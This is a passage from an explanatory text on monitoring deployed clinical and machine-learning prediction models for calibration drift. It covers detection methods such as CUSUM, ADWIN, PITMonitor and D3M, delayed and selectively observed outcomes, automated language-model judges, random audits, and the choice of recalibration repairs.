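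A full calibration curve needs more data because each part of it depends mainly on nearby cases. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 samples of 100 patients from a population in which the COVID-19 model was perfectly calibrated. Among patients with predicted risks below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about zero to 30%. With 949 patients, the curves still differed by 5 to 15 percentage points over most of the range. A monitoring team can reasonably aim for a precise curve near its decision threshold and accept less precision elsewhere.

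Changes are even harder to detect in subgroups. If a group makes up a tenth of the 2,000 cases, the model predicts 20 events in it, and the standard error of the group's O:E ratio is 0.21. A fall to 0.80, which is clear in the whole population, is less than one standard error in the subgroup. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, with a test set of about 34,000 operations on US veterans. Women had fewer than a tenth of the operations, and only about 1% of patients died. The O:E ratio for deaths within 30 days was 0.34 lower for women than for men, but the 95% interval ran from 0.67 lower to 0.09 higher. If a dashboard shows no significant difference between groups of this size, that is only weak evidence that there is none.

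### Choosing a window

Most dashboards calculate each measure over a window of recent cases. A short window makes the measure noisy, but a long one is slow to show a sudden change because most of its cases still predate the change.

The table assumes 500 outcomes a week, a 10% base rate and an alarm when the O:E ratio is two standard errors below 1. The last two columns show how many weeks after a sudden fall the average ratio in the window crosses the limit.

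| Window | Standard error | Alarm below | Fall to 0.80 | Fall to 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.134 | 0.73 | never | never |
| 4 weeks | 0.067 | 0.87 | 3 weeks | never |
| 12 weeks | 0.039 | 0.92 | 5 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 26 weeks | 0.026 | 0.95 | 7 weeks | 14 weeks |
| 52 weeks | 0.019 | 0.96 | 10 weeks | 20 weeks |

"Never" applies to the average, but individual weeks vary. After a fall to 0.80, the one-week window would cross its limit in about three weeks out of ten, but an operator who had seen earlier false alarms might ignore the alert. Only the 52-week window could be expected to detect a fall to 0.95, and it would take 39 weeks. No window is best for every change, so a team worried about both sudden failures and slow drift should run a short and a long one together.

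Defining a window by cases instead of dates also helps, because precision then varies less when admissions surge or drop sharply. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models for COVID-19 patients in New York City that checked calibration on a window of 2,000 patients, which moved forward 500 patients at a time. But 2,000 patients include 200 events at a base rate of 10% and only 20 at 1%. For the choice of how to update a model, *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* advises teams to consider the event rate as well as the sample size.

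### A weekly test at the 5% level

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in 5% of the samples where nothing has changed. If a team runs it every week on that week's new cases, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93

and the team should expect 2.6 of them. With six measures on the dashboard, it should expect nearly 16 a year, though they will often come in clusters because the measures share the same data.

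Repeatedly testing all the data since deployment produces fewer false alarms than running independent tests, because each week's total overlaps heavily with the last. In simulations from *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026), ten such tests at the 5% level produced a false alarm 21% of the time, compared with 40% for ten independent tests. For 52 tests on a growing dataset, the figure is about 32%. However, the older data dilute any recent change, so this approach takes longer to detect one.

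A team can divide the 5% among a fixed number of tests. In the same simulations, ten tests at 0.5% each brought the false alarm rate down to 3%. If the 5% were divided among 52 independent weekly tests, an alarm would require a deviation of 3.3 standard errors. With 500 outcomes a week, the O:E ratio would have to fall to 0.56 to trigger one. The team must also know in advance how many tests it will run, but a deployed system has no planned end date.

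False alarms are also a problem in language-model evaluation. *Who Drifted* (2026) studied pipelines in which one language model judges the output of another. A rolling test, which the paper describes as the industry default, raised false alarms on 75% of the drift-free streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

### Control charts

Manufacturers dealt with repeated testing decades ago by using the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which Page introduced in 1954. The chart adds up small pieces of evidence, so a persistent shift becomes visible even when no single batch looks unusual. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) adapts the chart to calibration.

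The operator first chooses a specific failure worth catching, such as true odds that are half the predicted odds. Each case then adds

W = ln(probability of the outcome if the failure has happened / probability of the outcome if the model is calibrated)

to a running total, which resets to zero whenever it would go negative:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)

If a patient has a predicted risk of 20% but the odds have halved, the true risk is 11.1%. W is then ln(0.889/0.8), or +0.105, if the event does not happen, and ln(0.111/0.2), or −0.588, if it does. While the model is calibrated, patients like this lower the total by 0.033 on average, which keeps it near zero. Once the odds halve, they raise it by 0.028 on average, and the total climbs until it crosses a limit.

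Separate charts can detect odds that are too low, odds that are too high, and slopes above or below 1. Each chart produces its own false alarms.

With a fixed limit, the false alarm rate depends on the mix of patients. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, examined more than 100,000 scenarios based on heart surgery data and found more false alarms when the average risk score was lower. Franck and colleagues therefore recalculate the limit at every step. They simulate thousands of sets of outcomes, assuming the current predictions are correct, and set the limit so that a chosen small share of the simulated totals exceeds it.

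They set that share at 0.5% in their tests, which implies a false alarm about once every 200 steps. The actual average was between 205 and 234 steps. When the true odds were double the predicted odds, the chart raised an alarm after an average of 37 steps with one case per step, and 20 steps with three cases per step. The predictions in these tests were spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a 10% base rate and an AUROC of 0.80, each case provides less than half as much information about a shift in the odds, so detection would take longer.

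*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) applied a CUSUM-type procedure to a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The procedure raised an alarm for the unchanged model during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed calibrated.

A CUSUM controls how often false alarms occur, but it will eventually raise one. That is acceptable if each alarm leads to an hour of checking, but not if it automatically shuts down the system.

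### The Davis detector

A CUSUM chart has to be set up to detect a specific kind of failure. In 2020, Davis and colleagues published a detector that doesn't require the failure to be specified, and they later applied it to ten years of data in a study of veterans' surgery.

The detector keeps a calibration curve and adjusts it slightly towards each new outcome, so recent cases count for more than old ones. It then measures the gap between each new prediction and the current curve, which gives a running series of calibration errors.

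A second algorithm, ADWIN (adaptive windowing), monitors that series. It keeps a window of recent errors and repeatedly compares the older part with the newer part. When the two averages differ by more than chance would likely explain, it drops the older part. The window grows while the system is stable and shrinks after a change. Davis and colleagues used a one-sided version that raises an alarm only when errors increase. It also returns the recent window, which contains mostly post-change cases that the team can use to repair the model.

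The study trained models on operations from 2013 and followed them through 1.57 million operations from 2014 to 2023. The detector led to two recalibrations of the mortality model, six of the readmission model and four of the pneumonia model. Two updates to each of the readmission and pneumonia models came in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted outcome rates. The updates kept calibration stable, but nobody knows when each change in real records happened, so these counts do not show how many alarms were false or late. The detector monitored all patients together, and some differences between men and women grew without a separate alarm.

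The window length is automatic, but the operator still has to choose how fast the curve moves. A fast curve follows noise and a slow one lags behind the change, as with a fixed window.

### Tests that remain valid at any time

Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that ADWIN limits false alarms within a window but not over an endless stream. Farran's alternative, PITMonitor, limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the system runs and however often someone checks the results.

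The idea comes from betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets only at fair odds. The chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. PITMonitor arranges its bets so that they are fair if nothing has changed and profitable if something has. It works as follows:

1. It converts each outcome into a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the model had given to a value that low or lower. This is the probability integral transform, or PIT. If a model gave a 90% chance that a journey would take an hour or less, and it took exactly an hour, the PIT is 0.90.
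2. It ranks the new PIT among all earlier ones and rescales the rank to lie between 0 and 1. If the system is stable, every rank is equally likely.
3. Before seeing each rank, it bets according to where past ranks fell. With only two bins and 60% of the stake on the lower one, the bet would multiply the money by 1.2 or 0.8, an average of 1 if both bins are equally likely. The multiplier is called an e-value.
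4. It multiplies the e-values together. Because the date of a change is unknown, it divides its starting money among bets that begin at every possible time t, with a share of 1/(t(t + 1)) for each. The total, called an e-process, follows the simple rule Mₜ = eₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + 1/(t(t + 1))).
5. It raises an alarm when the total reaches 20, which keeps the lifetime probability of a false alarm at or below 5%.

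Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after, and compared it with seven standard detectors at their default settings. The table shows four of the eight detectors.

| Detector | False alarms | Average delay, sudden change | Gradual change | Change that starts in part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 cases | 189 | 1,919 |
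| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| KSWIN | 97.1% | 16 | 172 | 656 |
| Page-Hinkley | 99.6% | 1 | 6 | 70 |

PITMonitor and ADWIN both detected the change in every stream where they had not already raised a false alarm. Page-Hinkley, a form of CUSUM, failed almost completely, probably more because of its default settings than because of the method itself. *Who Drifted* found that a tuned version controlled false alarms but missed a subtle change that an e-process detected.

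ADWIN did better than PITMonitor on every measure here, with fewer false alarms and shorter delays. The reason to use PITMonitor is its guarantee, which matters most for streams with far more than 2,500 stable cases, and the experiment did not test those. However, PITMonitor is also weakest after long stable periods. A bet that begins at case 2,501 starts with such a small stake that it must grow about 125-million-fold to trigger an alarm on its own. New cases also join the ranking, so the changed values gradually look normal and the evidence fades. Farran suggests resetting the histogram periodically.

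PITMonitor detects any change in calibration, including an improvement, but not miscalibration that was present from the start and has stayed constant. Its guarantee assumes that PITs are independent and follow one distribution until the change, so a seasonal cycle could cause alarms. The monitor may also miss a brief failure. The models in Farran's experiments predicted a continuous quantity. With yes-or-no outcomes, the monitor must add random noise to obtain a continuous PIT, and detection delays could be quite different.

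### Setting the alarm by the size of the harm

All these methods control how often a change appears by chance, but a real change can still be too small to matter. With a million outcomes and a 10% base rate, the standard error of the O:E ratio is 0.003, so a ratio of 0.99 is more than three standard errors from 1 even though it would change few decisions. With 200 outcomes, a ratio of 0.60 would be less than two standard errors from 1, but miscalibration that large could be doing serious damage.

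A better starting point is the largest error that users can tolerate. The clinic that phones patients above a 30% threshold accepts seven wasted calls for every three useful ones. Suppose it could tolerate nine wasted calls for every three useful ones. At that limit, a patient with a predicted risk of 30% would have a true risk of 25%. The true odds would be 0.78 times the predicted odds, which corresponds to a calibration intercept of −0.25. In the hospital model, a shift of that size gives an O:E ratio of 0.82. The clinic may have a different tolerance for underestimated risk, because missing a patient who needed help can do more harm than a wasted call.

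The team can then calculate how many outcomes it needs. With a 10% base rate, a single test at the 5% level needs about 1,800 outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the O:E ratio to 0.80, about 7,100 for a fall to 0.90 and about 28,000 for a fall to 0.95. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) also provides calculations of this kind for the AUROC and the slope. If the system produces only 1,000 outcomes a year, no test will detect a 5% error promptly, and the team needs more outcomes, a wider tolerance or evidence that does not depend on outcomes.

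Xu's mortgage study shows that detection can depend on whether an alarm tests for any change or only for a change larger than a set tolerance. Its main alarms required evidence that the calibration intercept had moved more than 0.10 from zero, or that the slope had fallen more than 0.10 below its original range. In data from 2016 onwards, the intercept alarm sounded in January 2018 for both the retrained model and one frozen in 2015, while the slope alarm never sounded for either. However, a rule that tests for any change in the slope signalled a fall in the frozen model in April 2018. That model's slope had probably changed, but there was not enough evidence that it had changed by more than the tolerance.

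The 2,000 cases from the start of this section pose the same difficulty. Their O:E ratio of 0.80 is clearly different from 1, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.93, so the team cannot be sure that the true ratio is below the tolerance limit of 0.82. Waiting for certainty would take many more outcomes, and patients would bear any harm from the delay. It makes sense to investigate when the ratio differs clearly from 1 and the best estimate is beyond the tolerance, and to require stronger evidence before a costly or irreversible step.

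Lu, Lu and colleagues prove that an alarm threshold that adapts over time can produce better model performance than any single fixed one. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using CUSUM charts to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI system that judges clinical output. Either an alarm from the chart or a report of serious harm would be enough to trigger a review in proportion to the risk.

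## What to do when outcomes arrive late, selectively or never

A monitoring test can use only recorded outcomes. Some outcomes arrive weeks after the prediction, some are recorded only for the cases that staff chose to check, and some change because staff acted on the prediction. These problems need different remedies, and a single system can have all three.

### Late outcomes

Delays varied widely among the four hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed.

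| System | Outcome | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care | 1 to 3 days |
| B | Sepsis | 3 to 14 days |
| C | Confirmed diagnosis | 2 to 8 weeks |
| D | Adverse outcome within 30 days | 7 to 30 days |

Suppose a system makes 500 predictions a week about an event with a 10% base rate. Detecting a fall in the O:E ratio to 0.80 takes about 1,800 outcomes, or just under four weeks of predictions. If outcomes arrive eight weeks late, the alarm would come nearly twelve weeks after the change, and the system would have made almost 6,000 predictions in that time.

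Using outcomes before they are complete can make a well-calibrated model look poorly calibrated. Suppose 1,000 patients have scans on the same day, 120 of them will have an adverse outcome within 30 days, and 60 of those outcomes happen by day 10. On day 10, a dashboard that counts everyone else as event-free will show an O:E ratio of 0.50 for a perfectly calibrated model. A dashboard that leaves out unresolved cases will show an event rate of 100%, because events are counted as soon as they happen but no patient can be counted as event-free until day 30. A team should group cases by prediction date and wait until the whole group reaches day 30. If half of all events normally happen by day 10, the team can also compare the 60 early events with the 60 expected by then.

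Some outcomes never arrive. *Monitoring Approaches for a Pediatric Chronic Kidney Disease Machine Learning Model* (Morse, Brown and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that predicts which children will develop chronic kidney disease 3 to 12 months after a hospital stay. After a year's wait for the outcomes of 1,270 admissions, 890 had too few follow-up tests to show whether the child had the disease. Only 20 of the other 380 were followed by the disease. The AUROC was 0.63, down from 0.76 in the development data, but with 20 events its standard error is about 0.07. Doctors may also have ordered more follow-up tests for children they were worried about, in which case the 380 would not represent the rest.

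### Outcomes for only some cases

When only some outcomes are observed, the effect on measured performance depends on how those outcomes are selected. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.84 and hid some of the outcomes.

| Outcomes that remain visible | Apparent AUROC | Apparent calibration |
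|---|---|---|
| A random half | 0.84 | Correct |
| Mostly hard cases | 0.68 | Correct |
| Mostly easy cases | 0.91 | Correct |
| All non-events, half of events | 0.84 | Overestimates risk |
| All events, half of non-events | 0.84 | Underestimates risk |

Selecting cases by their inputs has the same effect as covariate shift, and selecting them by their outcomes has the same effect as label shift. Selecting by inputs is certain to preserve calibration only if the model gives the right probability for every input, as this one did.

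A successful system can affect which outcomes are recorded. Corbin and colleagues built models that predict the results of blood tests, so that an alert could tell doctors not to order a test with a predictable result. If doctors comply, the easiest cases have no recorded outcome. In simulations using Stanford hospital records, the apparent AUROC fell by up to 20%, enough for a hospital to switch off a working system. The researchers recovered the true AUROC by withholding a random 5% of alerts and counting each resulting outcome 20 times. They excluded the results of tests that doctors would order despite an alert, because the doctors' reasons might not appear in the records.

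The same weighting works when staff review everything a system flags and a random sample of the rest. Suppose a language model screens 10,000 messages for fraud, and staff review all 1,000 that it flags and a random 300 of the other 9,000.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraud predicted | 400 | 180 | 580 |
| Fraud present | 400 | 450 | 850 |
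| Messages reviewed | 1,000 | 300 | 1,300 |
| Fraud found | 400 | 15 | 415 |
| Weight | 1 | 30 | |
| Weighted estimate of fraud | 400 | 450 | 850 |

In the flagged messages alone, the O:E ratio is 1.00 and the system seems to miss no fraud. Adding the 300 random reviews without weights raises the ratio only to 1.02, because staff found 415 frauds among the 1,300 reviewed messages and the model predicted 406. When each random review is weighted to represent 30 messages, the ratio is 850/580, or 1.47, and the system catches only 47% of the fraud. This estimate is rough because it depends on the 15 frauds found in the random reviews. Its 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 1.8, so the system underestimates fraud, but the size of the error is uncertain.

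Teams without a random sample sometimes estimate each case's chance of selection from its recorded inputs. This fails if the people who selected the cases knew something the records leave out. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms from emergency patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test. Among such patients, the models predicted who would need a stent or bypass with an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770. Among untested patients, the AUROC for a major cardiovascular event within 30 days was 0.381 to 0.478, so the models tended to give higher scores to patients at lower risk.

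Schubert and colleagues suggest that this happened because doctors send a patient with a normal-looking ECG for catheterisation only when something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore go together with disease, and the models learned this pattern, which does not hold for untested patients. The untested patients needed a substitute outcome because nobody had examined their arteries, but random errors in that outcome would pull the AUROC towards 0.5, not below it.

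In a simulation of the problem, weighting cases by their true chance of selection, calculated using information hidden from the model as well, fixed the reversed ranking, but weighting them by the model's inputs did not. A hospital rarely knows the true chance of selection unless it selects the patients at random itself.

### Outcomes that the prediction changed

When staff act on a model's warning and prevent the event it predicted, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of septic shock. Staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure remains stable.

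Suppose the hospital model's warnings lead to treatment for all 3,000 high-risk patients, and the treatment halves their risk from 40% to 20%, preventing 600 events. The O:E ratio drops from 1.00 to 0.80 and the AUROC from 0.767 to 0.704. If the treatment prevented three-quarters of these patients' events, the figures would be 0.70 and 0.661. A more effective treatment therefore makes the model look worse. In the case where treatment halves the risk, recalibrating the model would lower its predictions for these patients to 20%. At a treatment threshold of 30%, staff would then stop treating them, and the 600 events would no longer be prevented.

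A prediction can also look accurate because it helped cause the outcome. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outlook, those patients may do badly as a result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses when deploying a model harms patients even though its discrimination stays good, and finds that a loss of discrimination may be a sign of benefit.

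A random audit of records cannot solve this, because no reviewer can tell what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* discusses withholding the model's output for randomly chosen patients, which allows accurate measurement but may put those patients at risk once the tool has become part of standard care. In the hospital example, withholding warnings for 300 of the 3,000 high-risk patients would let the hospital measure the group's O:E ratio to within about 0.14, but it would also allow about 60 events that treatment would have prevented. Withholding an alert about an unnecessary blood test would do much less harm, because the only consequence would be the unnecessary test.

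A hospital can avoid this drawback by running the model silently before launch, as Morse and colleagues did, though that doesn't measure performance in later years. For models already in use, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes monitoring performance under specified conditions instead of overall. A team could, for example, check calibration separately for treated and untreated patients. But staff choose whom to treat, so this reintroduces the selection problem.

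Kopanitsa did not model this feedback, and it might explain part of the results. Successfully treating high-risk patients would lower both the calibration slope and the intercept, and both fell most in Systems A and B, which prompted staff to act through an escalation list or alerts.

An AI system can also change an event's recorded label without changing the event. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* describes a laboratory system whose output influenced how staff classified samples. Those classifications later became data for retraining and testing the system, which affected its apparent performance. The remedy is for people to label some cases without seeing the system's output.

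### Estimating accuracy from confidence

When no outcomes are available, a simple way to estimate accuracy is to average the system's confidence. If a language model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence each, the method estimates that 900 are correct. If the model is right only 70% of the time, the estimate is still 90%, and it would stay there if accuracy fell to 50%. In general,

true accuracy = average confidence − average overconfidence

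and the method assumes that the last term is zero. It therefore can't detect a loss of calibration, because it takes calibration for granted.

The method works when the mix of inputs changes, as long as the model's confidence stays correct for each kind of input. Suppose a model is right on 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, and its average confidence on each kind matches those rates. If hard questions rise from 20% to 50% of the total, its accuracy and average confidence both fall from 84% to 75%. Recalibrating at launch makes the method accurate at launch but does not protect it against later changes in the facts.

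Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can avoid this limitation without further assumptions. They imagine two situations in which a model receives the same input and gives the same score, but 25% of the answers are correct in one and 75% in the other. Without outcomes, any method must report the same probability in both, so it is wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one.

### Estimating it from disagreement

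D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring) uses a different assumption. Several versions of a model can fit the training data about equally well. If they start to disagree on new inputs, the training data did not settle what the right answers there should be, and the deployed model may be wrong. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, describe three stages:

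1. **Train.** The developer trains a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs for each input instead of a single one. The average of this range gives the deployed model's prediction.
2. **Calibrate.** D3M draws a random batch of held-out cases and samples many alternative sets of predictions for it. It records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the deployed model. Repeating this with many batches shows how much disagreement is normal.
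3. **Deploy.** D3M makes the same calculation for a batch of new inputs. With a false alarm rate of 10%, it raises an alarm if the disagreement reaches the top 10% of the normal range.

The deployment stage needs neither outcomes nor the original training data.

The mathematical guarantees apply to an idealised version of D3M for yes-or-no classification, when only the inputs change and the correct answer to each input stays the same. Under these conditions, the false alarm rate stays close to its chosen level if there is enough training data. D3M reliably detects a harmful shift if the maximum disagreement is higher on the new inputs than on the old ones and the batch is large enough. But some harmful shifts do not raise the maximum disagreement, particularly if the original model was poorly trained. For these shifts, the bound on the detection rate is proportional to the false alarm rate,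 however large the batch.

D3M assumes that the correct answer for a given input doesn't change, so it can miss concept shift. When Vietnam merged its provinces, the same question had a new answer overnight, but D3M's inputs and the disagreement it measures would have been the same as the day before. D3M would also miss a fall in every patient's risk if the mix of patients stayed the same.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three harmful shifts: heart disease records from different hospitals, a newer version of a standard set of photographs, and tissue slides from different hospitals. The table compares D3M's detection rate with that of Detectron, an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and has to fine-tune models during deployment.

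| Data | Batch size | D3M | Detectron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 38% | 24% |
| Heart disease | 20 | 25% | 57% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 69% | 82% |
| Photographs | 50 | 74% | 83% |
| Tissue slides | 50 | 99% | 96% |

D3M's detection rate on the heart data varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for batches of 50. A classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones detected 98% of the shifts in the same data, but only 4% of those in the photographs.

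D3M's ability to detect decline over time remains untested. The researchers trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then tracked its performance in half-year steps. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M rightly raised few alarms. D3M did detect a real decline in the same data, but that decline came from applying a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 to older patients.

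### Operational signals

Missing inputs and delayed data are visible as soon as a system makes a prediction. Kopanitsa measured how closely such signals tracked the calibration slope. The coefficients below are standardised, so they show the relative strength of each association. A negative coefficient means the slope was lower when the signal was higher.

| Signal | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
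| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Data delay | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Change in available features | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Change in base rate | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Change in patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

The associations for missing inputs and data delay kept the same direction in all 12 alternative analyses. In Systems A and B, missing data increased most for recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. A model without these inputs has less information about the patient, which could plausibly worsen its calibration.

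This is good evidence for watching these signals but not for relying on them as an alarm. Kopanitsa found that they changed before calibration or alongside it. Even a simultaneous signal would help System C, whose outcomes take up to eight weeks to arrive. But the study did not set an alarm threshold and count the correct, false and missed warnings. Missing inputs rose while calibration declined, but two things that both worsen over time can be associated without one causing the other. The signals may also fail elsewhere, because a hospital where treatment has improved but data arrive complete would see no operational signal.

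Comparisons of old and new inputs have the same weakness. In the kidney study, 66 of the model's 75 inputs had changed significantly, a classifier could tell old admissions from new ones with an AUROC of 0.71, and the distribution of predictions had shifted. These changes were visible a year before the outcomes were. But an alarm that goes off at every input change would also have gone off before this drop in performance. Morse and colleagues studied only one model with one such drop, and they caution that their results cannot be used to set alarm thresholds.

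### Automated judges as labels

Many companies use a second language model to grade the answers of the first. This supplies a label for every answer within seconds, but the judge also makes mistakes. Suppose a judge approves 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the true accuracy is 80%, the judge approves 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20, or 80% of answers, so its errors cancel out and the approval rate equals the true accuracy. If accuracy falls to 60%, the judge still approves 65%. If an update also makes the judge more lenient, so that it approves 40% of wrong answers, it approves 73% overall, and the dashboard shows a drop of 7 points instead of 20. A judge that has the same outdated facts as the system it grades will approve outdated answers.

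A human audit of randomly chosen answers can correct this:

corrected accuracy = share the judge approves + average of (human label − judge label) in the audit

where a label is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. With the lenient judge, people would approve on average 13 percentage points fewer answers in the audit, and 73% − 13% gives the true 60%. The judge still saves work. With the original judge, 200 human reviews would measure accuracy about as precisely as 400 reviews without a judge.

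If the judge reports a probability, that probability also needs checking. Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether a correction fitted on one subject works on another. They ran 1,176 transfers between subjects, using 13 judges and eight subjects, including mathematics, programming and summarisation. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds value by the same number, while Platt scaling multiplies by one number and adds another. The table covers the 448 main transfers, which used eight small open models as judges.

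| Correction | Labels from new subject | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, fitted on old subject | 0 | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt, fitted on old subject | 0 | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature, fitted on new subject | 16 | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt, fitted on new subject | 16 | −0.136 | 12% |

Using just 16 labels from the new subject gave better results than reusing the old subject's correction. The benefit was large for Platt scaling but small for temperature scaling, so choosing the simpler correction accounts for much of the gap between the best and worst methods. Before correction, the judges' average Brier score was 0.414, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. The best correction only brought it to about 0.24.

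Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one frontier model in the study, scored 0.232 before Platt scaling. Platt scaling fitted on another subject worsened its score by 0.052 on average, and Platt scaling with 16 new labels improved it by the same amount.

The difference in accuracy between subjects poorly predicted whether a correction would transfer. The correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. The study's labels came mostly from fixed rules and software tests, not people. It examined changes of subject, so it does not show how quickly a judge's calibration changes over time.

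### A permanent random audit

A small random audit provides the outcomes that the other methods lack. It should run for as long as the system does and take new cases every week, because a fixed test set cannot reflect new inputs or changed facts.

1. **Draw cases when the system makes the prediction.** Every case needs a known chance of selection above zero, including those that the system did not flag. Save that chance with the prediction, because the weight is 1 divided by it.
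2. **Sample some groups more heavily.** Cases near the decision threshold and small subgroups deserve more reviews than their numbers would give them. The weights correct for this in the overall figures.
3. **Set the size by the precision needed.** At an accuracy of 80%, 50 reviews a week measure accuracy to within about 11 percentage points each week and 3 points each quarter. Rare events need far more cases, or heavier sampling of high predictions.
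4. **Hide the system's answer from the reviewers.** Two people should label some of the cases independently, with a written rule for resolving disagreements.
5. **Follow up every selected case.** If outcomes are missing for 70% of the sample, as in the kidney study, it is no longer random. A hospital may have to contact patients or arrange tests, which is affordable only because the audit is small.
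6. **Run any automated judge on the same cases.** This measures the judge's current errors and shows when they change. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), on checking labels made by AI, warns that reviewing only flagged records misses the errors that matter most. When one person cannot read everything, its design has the person read all the records that the AI marked as positive or ambiguous, all those that conflict with other data, and a random sample of the rest.
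7. **Keep repair and testing apart.** If the team uses some audited cases to recalibrate the system, it should measure the result on others.
8. **Record what staff did after each prediction.** If they often act to prevent the event, the audit will make the system look worse than it is. The team should then decide, with ethical review, whether it can withhold some predictions at random.

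## Choosing the smallest repair that restores calibration

A team can use the recent outcomes from a random audit to repair a model as well as to test it. The repair can be as small as adding one number to every prediction's log-odds or as large as building a new model. A larger repair can correct more kinds of error, but the team has to estimate more numbers from the same outcomes, and each estimate adds some chance error. Clinical statisticians therefore look for the simplest repair that makes the predictions accurate enough for their intended use.

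### Four levels of calibration

In 2016, Van Calster and colleagues defined four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average prediction equals the event rate | O:E ratio of 1 |
| Weak | Predictions are also neither too extreme nor too moderate overall | Calibration intercept of 0 and slope of 1 |
| Moderate | Of the patients with a predicted risk of 10%, 10 in 100 have the event, and likewise at every other risk | Smoothed calibration curve close to the diagonal |
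| Strong | The prediction is right for every combination of inputs | No practical test |

A model can meet one level of calibration but not the next. The heart-attack model had mean calibration, with an O:E ratio of 1.01, but not weak calibration, because its slope was 0.72.

Moderate calibration still allows errors for particular groups. If a model predicts a 10% risk for each of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 60 of the men and 140 of the women have the event, the calibration curve is perfect at 10%. Strong calibration would require separate predictions of 6% for the men and 14% for the women.

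Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration utopic, and the score studied in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) illustrates why. The score uses 14 survey answers to identify American students who report a suicide attempt in the past year. One answer has six categories and the other 13 have three each, which gives about 9.6 million possible combinations. The study had outcomes for 68,682 students, so most combinations had no students.

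### What each repair changes

The repairs can also be ordered from smallest to largest. The event counts in the table are rough guides, because the number needed depends on the model and on how much error its users can tolerate.

| Repair | Numbers to estimate | Change it corrects | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | None | None, or an error too small to matter | Enough to show that the error is small |
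| Shift the intercept | 1 | Label shift, or concept shift that multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor | 100 to 200 events |
| Adjust intercept and slope | 2 | Predictions that are also too extreme or too moderate | At least 200 events |
| Fit a flexible curve | Several | Errors that vary along the range of predictions | At least 200 events and 200 non-events |
| Re-estimate the model | One per coefficient | Concept shift that changes the relative weights of the predictors | Several hundred events for 15 coefficients |
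| Replace the model | All of them | Inputs that no longer carry enough information | A full development dataset |

Shifting the intercept restores mean calibration, adjusting the slope as well restores weak calibration, and fitting a flexible curve restores moderate calibration. After any of these three repairs, patients who had the same original prediction still share the same prediction. Re-estimating the model can give them different predictions, which brings the model closer to strong calibration without reaching it.

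*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* applied three of the repairs to a model that predicts whether fertility treatment will lead to a birth. Some of the model's coefficients show what each repair does. ICSI is a form of IVF in which a technician injects a single sperm into the egg.

| Coefficient | Original | Intercept shifted | Intercept and slope adjusted | Re-estimated |
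|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.995 | −0.983 | −1.193 | −1.775 |
| Second treatment cycle | −0.239 | −0.239 | −0.178 | −0.226 |
| ICSI instead of IVF | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.161 | −0.006 |
| Male factor infertility | −0.101 | −0.101 | −0.075 | 0.051 |

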